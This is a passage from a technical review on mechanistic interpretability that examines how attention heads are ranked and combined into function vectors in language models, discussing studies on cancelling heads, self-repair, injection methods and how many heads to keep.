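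Their model has one attention layer with three heads, and its prediction is a weighted sum of three input features. The weight on each feature is the sum of the three heads' contributions. The training loss depends only on these totals, so training determines the totals but not each head's share. If the best total for a feature is 1, the loss is the same whether one head supplies all of it, two heads supply 0.5 each, or one head supplies 1.5 and another −0.5.

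The same overall computation can give individual heads very different scores, depending on how it is divided between them. Two heads that split it evenly can both get moderate scores, while an uneven split can make one head score very high and the other harmful. A head's high score can therefore reflect how the computation happens to be divided, as well as the importance of the information.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that when gradient descent trains this model from small random initial weights, each feature ends up almost entirely in one head, and chance determines which one. Their proof assumes noise-free data, weight matrices that never mix features, and training on the whole data distribution at every step, so it doesn't establish how a large language model divides features among its heads.

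Harmful heads arise in their model because two tasks conflict. One feature is useful for task 2 and irrelevant to task 1, but the model has to give it the same weight on both. Suppose the best weight is 2 for task 2 and 0 for task 1. Training settles on 1, which leaves a squared error of 1 on each task. If the head carrying this feature carries neither of the other two features, deleting the head reduces the error on task 1 to 0 and raises the error on task 2 to 4. Each of the other two features has a 2/3 probability of being in a different head from this one, so the probability that both are is 4/9.

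Nguyen and colleagues also looked for harmful heads in three real models with about 3 billion parameters each, from the Llama, Qwen and SmolLM families. For each of four tasks, they removed each head in turn, picked the ten whose removal helped most, and then tested removing each of the 175 possible sets of one to three of those heads. Removing the best set raised accuracy on separate test questions in all 12 combinations of model and task that they report, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain took SmolLM3 from 70.4% to 83.5% on arithmetic, which is far too much to be chance with 1,000 questions. Some of the other gains are less convincing, such as eight more programming problems solved out of 500.

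Their search has the same weakness as top-k selection, because it can only choose sets whose heads score well individually. It tests 120 of the almost 32 million possible sets of three among the 576 heads. Nguyen and colleagues point out that screening heads one at a time can exclude heads that help only in combination.

### Writers and cancellers

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) argues that the heads researchers select for function vectors include both "writers", which raise the model's score for the right answer, and "cancellers", which lower it. The main experiments use three Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters.

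Each prompt in these experiments has four examples and a query. Each example has two numbers from 0 to 7 and a label, A or B, that follows a hidden rule. In what Wang calls the hierarchical task, the rule compares the numbers with a threshold or with each other, such as labeling the pair A if their sum exceeds 7. In the modular task, the label depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

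Wang identified the two groups in two steps:

1. Direct logit attribution takes a head's output, subtracts the head's average output, and calculates how far the remainder directly pushes the model towards the correct label and away from the other one. This produces a list of 12 to 23 candidate heads for each model and task.
2. Path patching uses 200 pairs of prompts that have the same query but different rules. It changes a candidate's output while keeping later components from reacting, which isolates the head's direct effect. A head is a writer if it accounts for at least 5% of the difference between the two prompts in the right direction, and a canceller if it accounts for at least 5% in the wrong direction.

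Across the six model-task combinations, this gave 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head once for each combination in which it appears. The cancellers are mostly in the early and middle layers, and 23 of the 27 have a writer in an earlier layer. The two groups differ in more than the sign of their effect, since writers give 34% to 52% of their attention to the example labels, while cancellers give less to the labels and more to the punctuation between examples.

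Wang then removed each group by setting its heads' outputs to zero on 500 new prompt pairs. The table gives the change, in nats, in the natural log of the ratio between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect labels. The fourth column is the sum of the second and third.

| Task and model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Sum | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
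| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.40 | −0.43 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.23 | −0.14 |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | −0.78 |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.36 | −0.38 |

Removing the cancellers helped in all six cases, raising the log of the ratio of the two probabilities by 0.13 to 0.29 nats, which multiplies the ratio by 1.14 to 1.34. Accuracy rose by 2 to 7 percentage points, though the confidence interval excludes zero in only one case.

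The last two columns are the most useful for choosing a set of heads. Two effects with opposite signs always partly offset each other when added, so the reduced effect of removing both groups doesn't by itself show a cancelling circuit, although Wang treats it as the diagnostic sign of one. The measured joint effects differ from the sums of the separate effects by at most 0.09 nats, so the two groups hardly interact in these six cases. When Wang replaces the heads' outputs with their averages instead of zero, the effects are less additive, and removing both groups hurts performance by up to 0.18 nats more than the sum. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the models in a smaller follow-up, the separate effects are −0.44 and +0.11, which sum to −0.33, but the joint effect is only −0.03.

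Removing writers hurt performance and removing cancellers improved it in all nine follow-up tests, which included Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, two Qwen models and a medium-sized GPT-2. The evidence that these heads form a special population is weaker. As a control, Wang removed the other heads with the closest attribution scores available, and the selected heads had more than five times the effect. However, the selected heads' scores averaged 0.20 nats and the control heads' averaged 0.04, so one would expect about a fivefold difference in effect from the scores alone.

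The models also do poorly on these tasks. Before any intervention, they choose the correct label 55% to 61% of the time, while guessing between two equally common labels would give 50%. Opposed heads might be less prominent on tasks that models do well, such as naming capitals.

#### What a ranking by magnitude recovers

Wang compared the two groups with the 20 heads ranked highest by the usual method, mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average and measures how much the result changes.

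| Task | Writers in the top 20 | Cancellers in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 1 of 27 | 9 of 14 |
| Modular | 16 of 27 | 1 of 13 |

Choosing 20 heads at random in each model would capture about two of the writers and one of the cancellers on either task. The ranking therefore picks out one group and misses the other, and which group it picks out depends on the task. The hierarchical result is much worse for building a function vector, because the selection excludes most of the known writers and includes most of the known cancellers.

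#### How roles change between tasks

The labels carry over well between the two number tasks, where no head switches roles. They are less stable on vocabulary tasks. Wang removed the 410-million-parameter model's writers and cancellers on prompts asking for antonyms or capitals, and three of the four transfers kept the pattern.

In the fourth, the six cancellers from the hierarchical task were essential for antonyms. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.56 nats, over three times as much as removing the writers from the same task did. On capitals, removing the same six heads raised it by 0.14 nats.

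Wang suggests that the strongest canceller suppresses whatever the examples demonstrate. That would hurt when the rule asks for a demonstrated label and help when it asks for something else. This may be true of that head, whose role does change on antonyms. But removing it alone lowers the right answer there by only 0.07 nats, so it explains little of the group's 1.56-nat effect unless its own effect depends strongly on the other five heads.

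### Whether a signed score avoids the problem

Todd and colleagues rank heads by signed effect, which leaves out heads whose mean task activations lower the probability of the right answer. Keeping the sign prevents cancellation to the extent that cancellation comes from adding opposite effects.

Wang describes the standard method as ranking heads by the magnitude of their AIE, but acknowledges in a footnote that Todd and colleagues use the signed AIE. According to the footnote, cancellers have smaller positive AIEs than writers, so a signed ranking would usually miss the cancellers. Wang did not test how much the heads selected by signed AIE overlap with the two groups. The comparison with mean ablation doesn't answer this question, especially as cancellers dominate the top 20 on one of the two tasks.

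Another reason not to apply the result directly to the AIE is that Wang's method and the AIE use nearly complementary parts of a head's output, so they can be expected to disagree somewhat. Wang's attribution step subtracts a head's average output and scores the remainder, whereas the AIE patches in the average and discards the remainder. In the number tasks, the correct label varies from prompt to prompt, so a head can push strongly towards the right label on every prompt and still have an average output that favours neither label. Wang's method would count such a head as a writer, but its AIE would be close to zero.

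The same difference explains how a canceller could have a positive AIE. If the head suppresses the right answer on the corrupted prompt, replacing its output with a neutral mean stops the suppression and raises that answer's probability. The head then scores well even if its mean carries no information about the task.

One of Wang's experiments suggests that it can be useful to patch heads that normally lower the right answer, switching them off in this way. With the examples left correct, Wang replaced heads' outputs with their task means, either for all the candidate heads or for the writers only. Accuracy was higher in all six cases when all the candidates were patched. The advantage was 6.5 to 11.5 percentage points on the hierarchical task, but at most 2 on the modular one, which is four prompts out of 200. On the hierarchical task, patching only the writers made accuracy lower than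 the untouched model's. Wang's explanation is that the cancellers keep suppressing answers if they are left unpatched. The full candidate list also contains heads with small direct effects, so the cancellers may not account for the whole difference.

Averaging over tasks can also hide a head's negative effect on one of them, even when the scores are signed. A head that raises the probability by 0.10 on one task and lowers it by 0.06 on another has a pooled AIE of 0.02, which may be just enough to include it in the set used for both tasks. The group of heads that reversed its role on antonyms shows that such cases are realistic, and a researcher can detect them by checking each task's AIE before averaging.

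### Later heads that compensate

Patching a head changes what all the later layers receive, and later heads may counteract the change. Researchers call this self-repair. A backup head does little while another head is working and takes over when that one fails.

Backup heads mainly distort removal tests. If a head normally adds 2 logits to the right answer and a backup adds 1.5 when that head is removed, the right answer's logit falls by only 0.5. Backup heads distort the AIE less because its mean task activations come from intact prompts, where the backup is mostly inactive. Patching in the backup's mean activation therefore does little to restore the right answer, and the backup scores low. This low score is appropriate for building a function vector, which needs the heads that normally contribute to the answer.

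Compensation in the other direction affects the AIE more. Suppose that patching head P adds 2 logits to Paris in a corrupted run, but a later head R lowers any word the model already favours and removes half of the gain. P's measured gain is then 1 logit. If the experimenter also patches R, its output is fixed at its mean and no longer changes in response to P, so P's full 2 logits reach the output. If R's mean has no effect of its own, patching R alone scores zero, but patching it with P doubles P's measured effect. The pair then has a positive interaction even though P's contribution doesn't require anything from R.

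An experimenter can prevent such reactions while scoring the heads. *HydraHead* corrupts one head at a time in an otherwise intact run and holds the outputs of all later attention heads at their original values. The measured change is then closer to the head's direct effect, and backup heads can't mask it. However, heads that work by influencing later heads now appear unimportant, so *HydraHead* traces them separately. It measures how much each earlier head contributes through the important heads already found, and repeats this until new contributions disappear. For retrieving facts from long texts, two rounds are roughly enough.

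Freezing later heads in the same way would probably exclude too much of the effect of function-vector heads. In GPT-J, these heads are mostly in the early-middle layers, so much of their effect likely passes through later heads. Later heads are also not frozen when a function vector is used. It therefore makes sense to choose a set of heads by measuring the joint effect of the whole set with later heads unfrozen.

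### Interactions that come only from the probability scale

An interaction in probability doesn't always mean that the heads affect one another. If an answer starts at log-odds of −6 and three heads each add 2 logits to it, whether or not the others are present, each head alone raises the answer's probability by 0.016. Together they bring the log-odds to 0 and raise the probability by 0.498, over ten times the sum of the separate gains.

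The same three heads would look like duplicates on an easier prompt. Starting from log-odds of 0, each head alone raises the probability by 0.381, but all three together raise it by only 0.498, less than half the sum of their separate effects.

On a single prompt, this kind of non-additivity does not make the ranking worse. The heads' contributions simply add to the starting log-odds, and the probability always rises with the log-odds, so the heads with the largest individual effects still form the best set.

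Averaging over prompts removes this guarantee. Suppose an easy prompt starts at a logit of 0 and a hard one starts at −6. Four heads each add 2 logits on the easy prompt only, and three other heads each add 2 logits on the hard prompt only. The heads for the easy prompt have AIEs of 0.19 and the others have AIEs of 0.008, so the top four are all heads for the easy prompt. Their joint effect is 0.25, because the easy prompt's probability can rise by no more than 0.5 and the hard prompt's doesn't change. One head for the easy prompt and the three for the hard prompt would achieve 0.44. Ranking by average change in probability therefore gives a worse set of heads here, even though their effects add exactly in logits.

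Recomputing the interactions in log-odds for each prompt can separate the two kinds. *HydraHead* uses logit differences for its scores partly because they are approximately linear in the residual stream. Suppose the example with heads A to F describes one prompt, on which the right answer starts at a probability of 0.10. If the logit contributions of A and C added up, the two heads would raise the probability by 0.31. The measured joint effect is 0.45, so about a quarter of their interaction of 0.20 comes from the scale and the rest is real interaction. For A and B, adding the logit contributions would give a gain of 0.50 instead of the measured 0.21, so the probability scale hides part of the duplication.

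A quicker check on a single prompt can also reveal interactions between heads. If B has a larger effect than C when each is measured alone, but A and C together outperform A and B, some of these heads must interact. A change of scale can't produce such a reversal when contributions add in logits.

### Changing one head and changing many

Measurements of a different intervention show how far the effects of single heads can be from the effect of a large set. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (Li, Tai and colleagues, 2026) replaces a head's attention weights with a fixed average pattern to save computation. This intervention is closer to partly disabling a head than to restoring one. The paper measures the harm as the percentage increase in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text.

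They studied a model with 144 heads, halfway through its training. A fixed pattern could approximate 118 of these heads well enough, and they measured how much replacing each one alone hurt the model's performance. They then tested which simple scores predict this effect. The best predictor was how much the replacement changes the direction of the residual stream, with a rank correlation of 0.81. A score for how much the head's attention varies between texts reached 0.72.

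Li and colleagues scored each head for duplication by comparing its output with that of the most similar head in the same layer. The rank correlation between this score and the harm from replacing the head was −0.01, so heads with a close match were no less harmful to replace than others. Similar outputs within a layer seem to be a poor guide to whether one head can make up for the loss of another, though this comparison would miss duplicates in different layers.

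Li and colleagues next replaced 36 heads at once, choosing them by either of the two better scores. The two sets shared 23 heads.

| Score used to choose the heads | Average cost of one head | Cost of 36 heads at once | Cost after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the residual stream | 0.033% | 4.14% | 0.79% |
| Variation in attention | 0.058% | 5.09% | 0.67% |

If the damage from removing each head added up, removing 36 heads with these averages would do about 1.2% and 2.1% damage. The measured damage is roughly 3.5 and 2.4 times as large. The comparison is approximate because Li and colleagues measured the joint damage on different texts, but the gap is large. Duplicate heads would produce this pattern, since removing one does little damage while the other remains, and removing both does a lot. If heads were restored instead, the same duplicates would make the joint effect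 smaller than the sum of the individual effects.

The score that better predicted the harm from replacing a single head also chose the set whose replacement did less harm at first. The order reversed only after 2,500 more training steps, during which the model could adapt to the replacement. Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to interactions between heads, to adaptation, or to both. A function vector acts on a model that gets no further training, so the harm before adaptation is what matters here. At that stage, the single-head measurements ranked the two sets correctly but underestimated the harm from replacing each by a factor of two to four.

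## Combining the selected heads and testing the result

The AIE measures the effect of replacing one head's output, at that head's own location in the model, with its mean output for the task. The usual function vector is the sum of the selected heads' means, which experimenters insert at a single layer. A well-chosen set of heads can fail at this step, so a poor function vector isn't necessarily evidence of a poor ranking.

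### The formula and the first results

Write $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of selected heads. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of their mean task activations, and the experimenter adds it to the residual stream after some layer $q$, at the last token of a new prompt:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal{A}} \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}, \qquad\qquad h_q \leftarrow h_q + v_t$$

The layers after $q$ then process the changed stream. Todd and colleagues add the vector about a third of the way through the model, which they found works well. The table gives their accuracies without and with the function vector, including for GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters.

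| Model | Layer | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 9 of 28 | 39.1% → 90.8% | 5.5% → 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 15 of 44 | 32.5% → 90.7% | 6.7% → 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 26 of 80 | 52.3% → 96.5% | 8.2% → 83.8% |

These figures are averages over six tasks and include only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten good examples. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J with function vectors reached 80.4% accuracy when given shuffled examples and 46.1% when given none.

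For comparison, Todd and colleagues averaged GPT-J's whole residual stream over the intact prompts and added that average instead of the function vector. Accuracy was 79.5% with shuffled examples but 9.5% with no examples. The average includes much that is unrelated to the task, and it lacks the outputs of heads in later layers. Either could explain why it does so much worse than the function vector.

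Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In one experiment without examples, GPT-J with the function vector scored 83.2% on capitals but 19.7% on putting verbs into the past tense. On a few tasks, such as synonyms and naming an athlete's sport, the vector had little effect at any layer.

Accuracy also misses some of the vector's effect because it counts only the model's first choice. With the English-French vector, GPT-J mistranslates "wolf", but the vector still greatly raises the probability of the first letters of "loup". The AIE would reflect at least part of such a rise.

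Function vectors work best when added in the early and middle layers, and their effect drops sharply about two thirds of the way through the model (after layer 48 of 80 in Llama 2 70B). If a vector only made the answer words more likely, it would work about as well near the last layer. Todd and colleagues conclude that it triggers computations in later layers, so it has to be added early enough for them to run.

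### What changes between scoring and use

Patching replaces a head's output, whereas adding the function vector keeps that output and adds the head's mean output to it. Suppose a head produces $g+u$ on intact prompts and $g$ on corrupted ones, where $g$ is the same for any text that ends in this format and $u$ describes the task. Patching changes the residual stream by $u$. Adding the mean changes it by $g+u$, so the stream contains $g$ twice. If $g$ is large compared with $u$, a function vector built from ten such heads consists mostly of these extra copies of each head's $g$.

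The sum also adds most heads' contributions at a different layer from usual. The ten heads that Todd and colleagues use for GPT-J are in layers 8, 8, 9, 9, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 24. Adding the sum at layer 9 puts the contributions of six heads in early, one of them by fifteen layers, and those of the two heads in layer 8 in one layer late. Adding information early may help, because more layers can use it, or hurt, because the layers in between can alter or overwrite it.

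Todd and colleagues justify the sum by pointing out that nearby layers share a vector space, and they cite evidence that swapping adjacent layers changes a model's behaviour little. This argument is reasonable for moving a vector from layer 11 to layer 9, but much weaker for moving one from layer 24.

Finally, the AIE is measured on shuffled prompts, but researchers often test function vectors on prompts with no examples. With the same heads, vector and layer, GPT-J's accuracy is 33 points lower on prompts without examples than on shuffled ones. A shuffled prompt already provides the format and the type of answer, so the AIE doesn't measure how well the heads supply them.

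To test the effect of location, Todd and colleagues added each head's mean at that head's own layer in GPT-J, which is called per-head injection. On shuffled prompts, this matched the summed vector on all six tasks. Without examples, it matched on most tasks but did worse on English-French translation and better on the past tense. Summing the heads therefore usually does little harm to performance in this model. Because they still added the means instead of replacing the heads' outputs, they did not test the effect of the surplus copies.

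### Crossing the choice of heads with the way of combining them

Most tests of function vectors either change only the heads or keep the heads fixed and change everything else. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) varied how they selected heads, built the vector and injected it. Their alternative to the AIE comes from a "mean field", a prediction of a head's average output, based on how the head usually attends from one kind of token to another across a large body of text.

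#### The deviation score

Their few-shot prompts end in a colon, as in "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:". For each head, Adler and colleagues take the mean output at the final colon over a task's prompts and subtract the output that the mean field predicts for colons in ordinary text, $\hat a_{\ell j}$:

$$r_{\ell j} = \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t} - \hat a_{\ell j}$$

They rank heads by the length of $r_{\ell j}$, so a head scores highly if the task's prompts make it behave unusually. Scoring every head takes only one ordinary run per prompt, with no corrupted prompts or patching. But the score doesn't measure whether the unusual behaviour helps the model answer. In the example above, $r$ estimates $u$, and subtracting the prediction removes $g$.

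The vector $r$ can also replace the raw mean in the function vector. This gives two ways to select ten heads and two ways to construct their vectors. Adler and colleagues tested all four combinations with both summed and per-head injection.

#### Results in Gemma-2-2B

The main tests use Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 208 heads, on six tasks with 60 word pairs each. Adler and colleagues split each task's pairs three times, each time using 20 to extract the vectors and 40 to test them, which gives 120 test queries per task. The test prompts contained no examples.

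They computed a separate AIE ranking for each task from 20 intact and only 10 corrupted prompts. With ten prompts, the two heads in the earlier example, with true AIEs of 0.010 and 0.008, would appear in the wrong order about 45% of the time. The top of the ranking is probably reliable, since the same head came first on all six tasks, but some of the lower places must be close to arbitrary.

The two rankings shared only two or three of their ten heads on each task, though this is more than the roughly half a head that two random sets would share on average. The heads ranked highest by average indirect effect are mostly in layers 12 to 15, while those with the largest deviations are mostly in layers 6 to 9.

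The table shows the percentage of test queries that the model answered correctly. For the heads ranked by deviation, it gives the accuracy for the better of the two vector constructions.

| Task | AIE heads, summed, raw means | AIE heads, summed, deviations | AIE heads, per-head, raw means | AIE heads, per-head, deviations | Deviation heads, summed | Deviation heads, per-head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
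| Antonym | 57 | 82 | 79 | 86 | 79 | 79 |
| Capital | 91 | 91 | 90 | 88 | 1 | 20 |
| Past tense | 47 | 87 | 80 | 89 | 96 | 97 |
| Country's language | 27 | 40 | 27 | 32 | 40 | 60 |
| Country's currency | 7 | 38 | 53 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| English to French | 0 | 10 | 3 | 24 | 38 | 71 |

Neither ranking is better overall. With per-head injection, the AIE heads do clearly better on capitals and currencies, the deviation heads do better on the past tense, languages and translation, and the two sets are statistically indistinguishable on antonyms. With summed injection, the two sets also tie on languages, and the other comparisons have the same outcome.

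The failures on capitals and currencies show the weakness of a score that ignores the answer. The heads that respond most strongly to a list of countries and capitals are apparently not the ones that make the model name a capital. A simpler ranking, by the length of the raw mean, does no better on capitals. Its heads scored zero at every strength Adler and colleagues tried, which they attribute to the ranking selecting heads whose outputs are long for reasons unrelated to the task.

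The AIE's failures are harder to explain. Adler and colleagues note that the AIE has less room to rise when the corrupted prompt already makes the right answer likely, which adds noise to the ranking. The right answer's average starting probability was 0.35 for antonyms and 0.28 for currencies, but only 0.04 for translation. This explanation doesn't fit the results, because the AIE heads do well on currencies and worst on translation. A very low starting probability also keeps the gains small and can hide helpful heads, which may have happened with translation. Using only ten corrupted prompts would make this problem worse.

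#### The same heads with different vectors

The first four result columns in the table use the same heads. Averaged over the six tasks, the standard recipe of summing the raw means gives 38%. Injecting the raw means per head gives 55%, summing the deviation vectors gives 58%, and injecting the deviation vectors per head gives 66%. On currencies, someone who tried only the standard function vector would get 7% and might well discard a selection of heads that can reach 76%.

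Which ranking does better also depends on the recipe. With summed raw means, the deviation heads average 42% and the AIE heads 38%. With deviation vectors injected per head, the AIE heads average 66% and the deviation heads 54%. These averages combine tasks with opposite results, so a different choice of tasks could easily change them, but they show that using the same recipe for both sets of heads doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

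Over all the combinations, per-head injection averaged 0.570 and summed injection 0.442, a highly significant difference. Per-head injection also helps with function vectors built from instructions. However, the two methods also differed in strength. Adler and colleagues multiplied the vectors by 10 for per-head injection, while for the sum they chose one layer and strength in a separate sweep and used these for all selections. The 13-point gap is therefore between two particular settings, and tuning the layer and strength separately for each task could remove part of it.

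Adler and colleagues conclude that the injection method doesn't bias their comparison of the two rankings, because summing lowers the AIE heads' score by 12.5 points and the deviation heads' score by 13.0. This holds on average across both kinds of vector. With raw means alone, summing lowers the AIE heads' score by about 17 points and the deviation heads' score by about 10, so the standard recipe seems to put the AIE selection at a disadvantage in this model.

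The surplus copies are a plausible explanation for why deviation vectors help the AIE heads so much, though the question is still open. AIE heads are selected by replacing their outputs, which changes the stream by $\bar a - a(\tilde p)$, the mean minus the head's current output. If the head's output on a prompt without examples is close to its usual output at a colon, adding $r$ makes nearly the same change as replacement, whereas adding the raw mean doesn't. The deviation heads don't reliably benefit from the subtraction, and with summed injection they do slightly worse.

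Adler and colleagues also report that the best results with summed injection usually come from mixing the methods, pairing AIE heads with deviation vectors or deviation heads with raw means. The advantage of raw means for deviation heads depends on how the vectors are injected. When they injected the vectors per head, deviation vectors matched or beat raw means in ten of twelve comparisons, including nearly all of those with deviation heads.

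#### A check on GPT-J

Adler and colleagues checked their version of the AIE by running it on GPT-J and comparing the top ten heads for each of three tasks with the ten that Todd and colleagues published. They recovered 7 of the published heads on antonyms, 8 on capitals and 7 on the past tense, and the top five on antonyms were the same. Two random sets of ten heads would share 0.2 on average. Adler and colleagues say the published ranking averages over about 40 tasks, but it uses 18.

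This agreement is good, given that one ranking is for a single task and the other pools many. It suggests that, for each of these tasks in GPT-J, pooling changes only two or three of the top ten heads. Those changes could reflect real differences between tasks or noise in the scores, and this comparison can't distinguish the two.

The choice of heads and vectors mattered a lot in Gemma-2-2B but made almost no difference in GPT-J. Adler and colleagues injected either the published heads or the deviation heads, with either raw means or deviation vectors. All four combinations scored 84% to 86% on antonyms, 76% or 77% on capitals, and 97% to 100% on the past tense. Sets of ten random heads scored 0% or 1%. On the past tense, the two selections had only four heads in common, so quite different sets can work about equally well, and a set that works isn't necessarily the best.

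The past-tense result also differs sharply from the 19.7% that Todd and colleagues measured with the same ten heads in the same model. Adler and colleagues injected the means per head at double strength, with a different prompt format and different words, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the injection. But it rules out the selected heads as the reason for the low score.

### Function vectors across many models

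The early results came from a few models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested function vectors on 11 tasks in models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They tried every layer and also varied the number of heads and a strength multiplier $s$, which changes the injection to

$$h_q \leftarrow h_q + s\,v_t$$

The multiplier is useful because the sum of a few heads' outputs can be short compared with the residual stream, though adding more heads usually makes it longer. The tested multipliers ranged from 0.5 to 64.

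For comparison, they tested task vectors. This method takes the whole residual stream at one layer from a prompt with examples and uses it to replace the stream in a prompt without examples, so it doesn't select heads. The table shows how often each method, when applied at the best layer, recovered a given share of the model's accuracy with five examples.

| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
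|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% of model-task pairs | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% |

The default settings are a strength of 1 and either 2 or 16 heads, or 2 or 64 in the largest models. Da Silva and colleagues find function vectors "extremely brittle", and the results support that judgment of the method. Even the 52% overstates the method's performance, because luck raises some of the scores. A model with 32 layers has roughly 2,000 combinations of layer, strength and number of heads, and the study reports the best score among them on a test set of 50 words.

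The results are weaker evidence about whether the AIE picks the right heads. Da Silva and colleagues always ranked heads by their indirect effects and injected the sum at a single layer. They didn't compare the selected heads with random ones or with another ranking, and they didn't inject each head's output at its own location in the model. When a function vector fails in this study, the reason could be the ranking, the sum, or the way the model does the task.

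Changing only the strength and the number of heads raised the share of pairs reaching the 90% level from 20% to 52%, so much of the failure at default settings came from those settings and not from the ranking of the heads. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Where a task vector works and a function vector doesn't, the task information must be present at the last token, which suggests that it is lost in choosing the heads or summing their outputs.

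In one example from Da Silva and colleagues, Mistral-v0.3 7B on the capitals task, the function vector did nothing useful until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model. GPT-J came close to its best accuracy on the same task with two heads. Da Silva and colleagues take the Mistral result as some evidence that the task doesn't depend on a small group of heads in that model. But this test could miss a small group if the AIE ranks some of its members low because they only work together, or if their contributions don't work when added at a shared layer. Patching each of the top 16 or 32 heads at its own location in the model would help to distinguish these explanations.

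The Gemma 2 results are a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Da Silva and colleagues found that function vectors worked unevenly across these models and especially poorly in the one with 27 billion parameters. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, Adler and colleagues raised accuracy on currencies from 7% to 76% without changing the heads. It is unknown whether the same changes would help the 27-billion-parameter model, but the failure of a summed vector there is only weak evidence against the heads.

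### Finding the step that fails

When a function vector performs badly, a researcher can find the cause by changing one thing at a time:

1. Measure the model's accuracy with ten good examples and with none. If the two are close, or the model can't do the task even with examples, a function vector has nothing to recover.
2. Patch the whole set of heads at once on new corrupted prompts, setting each head to its mean in its own place. This gives the joint effect of the set, and the only change from the AIE is the number of heads.
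3. Hold the heads fixed and change the injection. Move from replacing the outputs to adding the means at the heads' own layers, and then to adding their sum at one layer. Try deviation vectors as well as raw means, and prompts without examples as well as shuffled ones.
4. Sweep the layer and the strength of the summed vector. Choose the best setting on one group of words and report the accuracy on another.
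5. Hold the injection fixed and change the heads. Compare the AIE selection with random heads from the same layers, and if possible with heads from another ranking.

The second step matters most because it shows whether a failure comes from the choice of heads or from summing their outputs. If the heads have a large joint effect in place but the summed vector fails, the ranking picked suitable heads and the problem lies in the summing. If the joint effect is small although every head scores well alone, the heads probably duplicate or counteract one another, or their scores were largely noise.

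Random heads should come from the same layers as the selected heads, because ranking by AIE might work only because it picks heads at the right depth. For GPT-J's ten heads, a matched control takes two of the other 14 heads in layer 8, two of the other 14 in layer 9, and one other head from each of the remaining six layers. Adler and colleagues' random sets show that ten arbitrary heads don't work in GPT-J, but this is a weaker test if those heads came from anywhere in the model. If the selected heads were no better than matched ones, they would beat all of 19 matched sets only 5% of the time. Scaling the random vectors to the same length as the real one also keeps differences in length from affecting the comparison.

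For a fair comparison, each set of heads needs its own sweep over the same layers and strengths. Adler and colleagues used one layer and strength for all sets to avoid favouring any of them through tuning, but a shared layer can still suit heads from layers 6 to 9 better than heads from layers 12 to 15. For GPT-J, trying eight strengths at all 28 layers on 40 words takes 8,960 runs, fewer than the 11,200 patched runs needed to score the heads on one task.

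| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The set works in place, but the summed vector fails at every layer and strength | The sum |
| The summed vector works only at an unusual layer or strength | The default settings |
| Adding deviation vectors works, but adding raw means doesn't | Output unrelated to the task |
| The set works on shuffled prompts, but not without examples | Missing information about the format or type of answer |
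| Matched random heads do about as well | The layers matter more than the ranking |
| The set fails in place, but another set of the same size works | The selection |

Wrong answers can also show whether a vector has an effect. Adler and colleagues injected a deviation vector for capitals into GPT-2 small, a much weaker model, and tested it on 120 queries. The model named a capital city every time, but the right one only once. The vector carried the type of answer, but the model failed to connect it to the country in the prompt. The near-zero accuracy alone would suggest that the vector had no effect.

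## How many heads to keep

A ranking doesn't set a cut-off, so a researcher also has to choose $k$, the number of heads to keep. A set that is too small can leave out heads that the task needs, while one that is too large includes heads that don't help with the task or that reduce performance on it. Researchers often take $k$ from earlier work instead of testing it.

### Where the usual numbers come from

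The table gives how many heads Todd and colleagues kept in each model. The last column shows how many they would have kept if they had kept exactly the same share of heads as in GPT-J.

| Model | Heads in the model | Heads kept | Share | Heads at GPT-J's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 448 | 10 | 2.2% | 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% | 23 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% | 36 |
| GPT-NeoX | 2,816 | 50 | 1.8% | 63 |
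| Llama 2 70B | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% | 114 |

Todd and colleagues tested how many heads to keep only on GPT-J. They built function vectors from different numbers of top-ranked heads and measured the model's accuracy on 18 tasks, using prompts without examples. On most tasks the improvement began to level off at about ten heads, though some tasks kept gaining with more. For the four larger models, they scaled GPT-J's number roughly in proportion to the number of heads in each model.

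Later researchers have copied either the number of heads kept or the share. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* uses ten heads in both GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, although Qwen3-4B has more than twice as many heads. Adler and colleagues also kept ten, which is 4.8% of the 208 heads in Gemma-2-2B. Yin and Steinhardt instead kept the top 2% in every model and cited Todd and colleagues for that figure.

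Keeping a fixed share of heads means keeping a different number in each model, because models divide their attention into heads differently. Pythia 1B has 128 wide heads and Pythia 1.4B has 384 narrower ones, so 2% is about three heads in the first and eight in the second. In Pythia 70M, which has 48 heads, 2% is a single head.

Scaling $k$ with the number of heads would make sense if larger models spread the same work over more heads. The highest AIE tends to fall slightly with model size, which fits this idea. But models of similar size can need very different numbers of heads. In the capitals example from Da Silva and colleagues, GPT-J was close to its best accuracy with two heads, while a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters needed at least 128, so no single number or share of heads would suit both.

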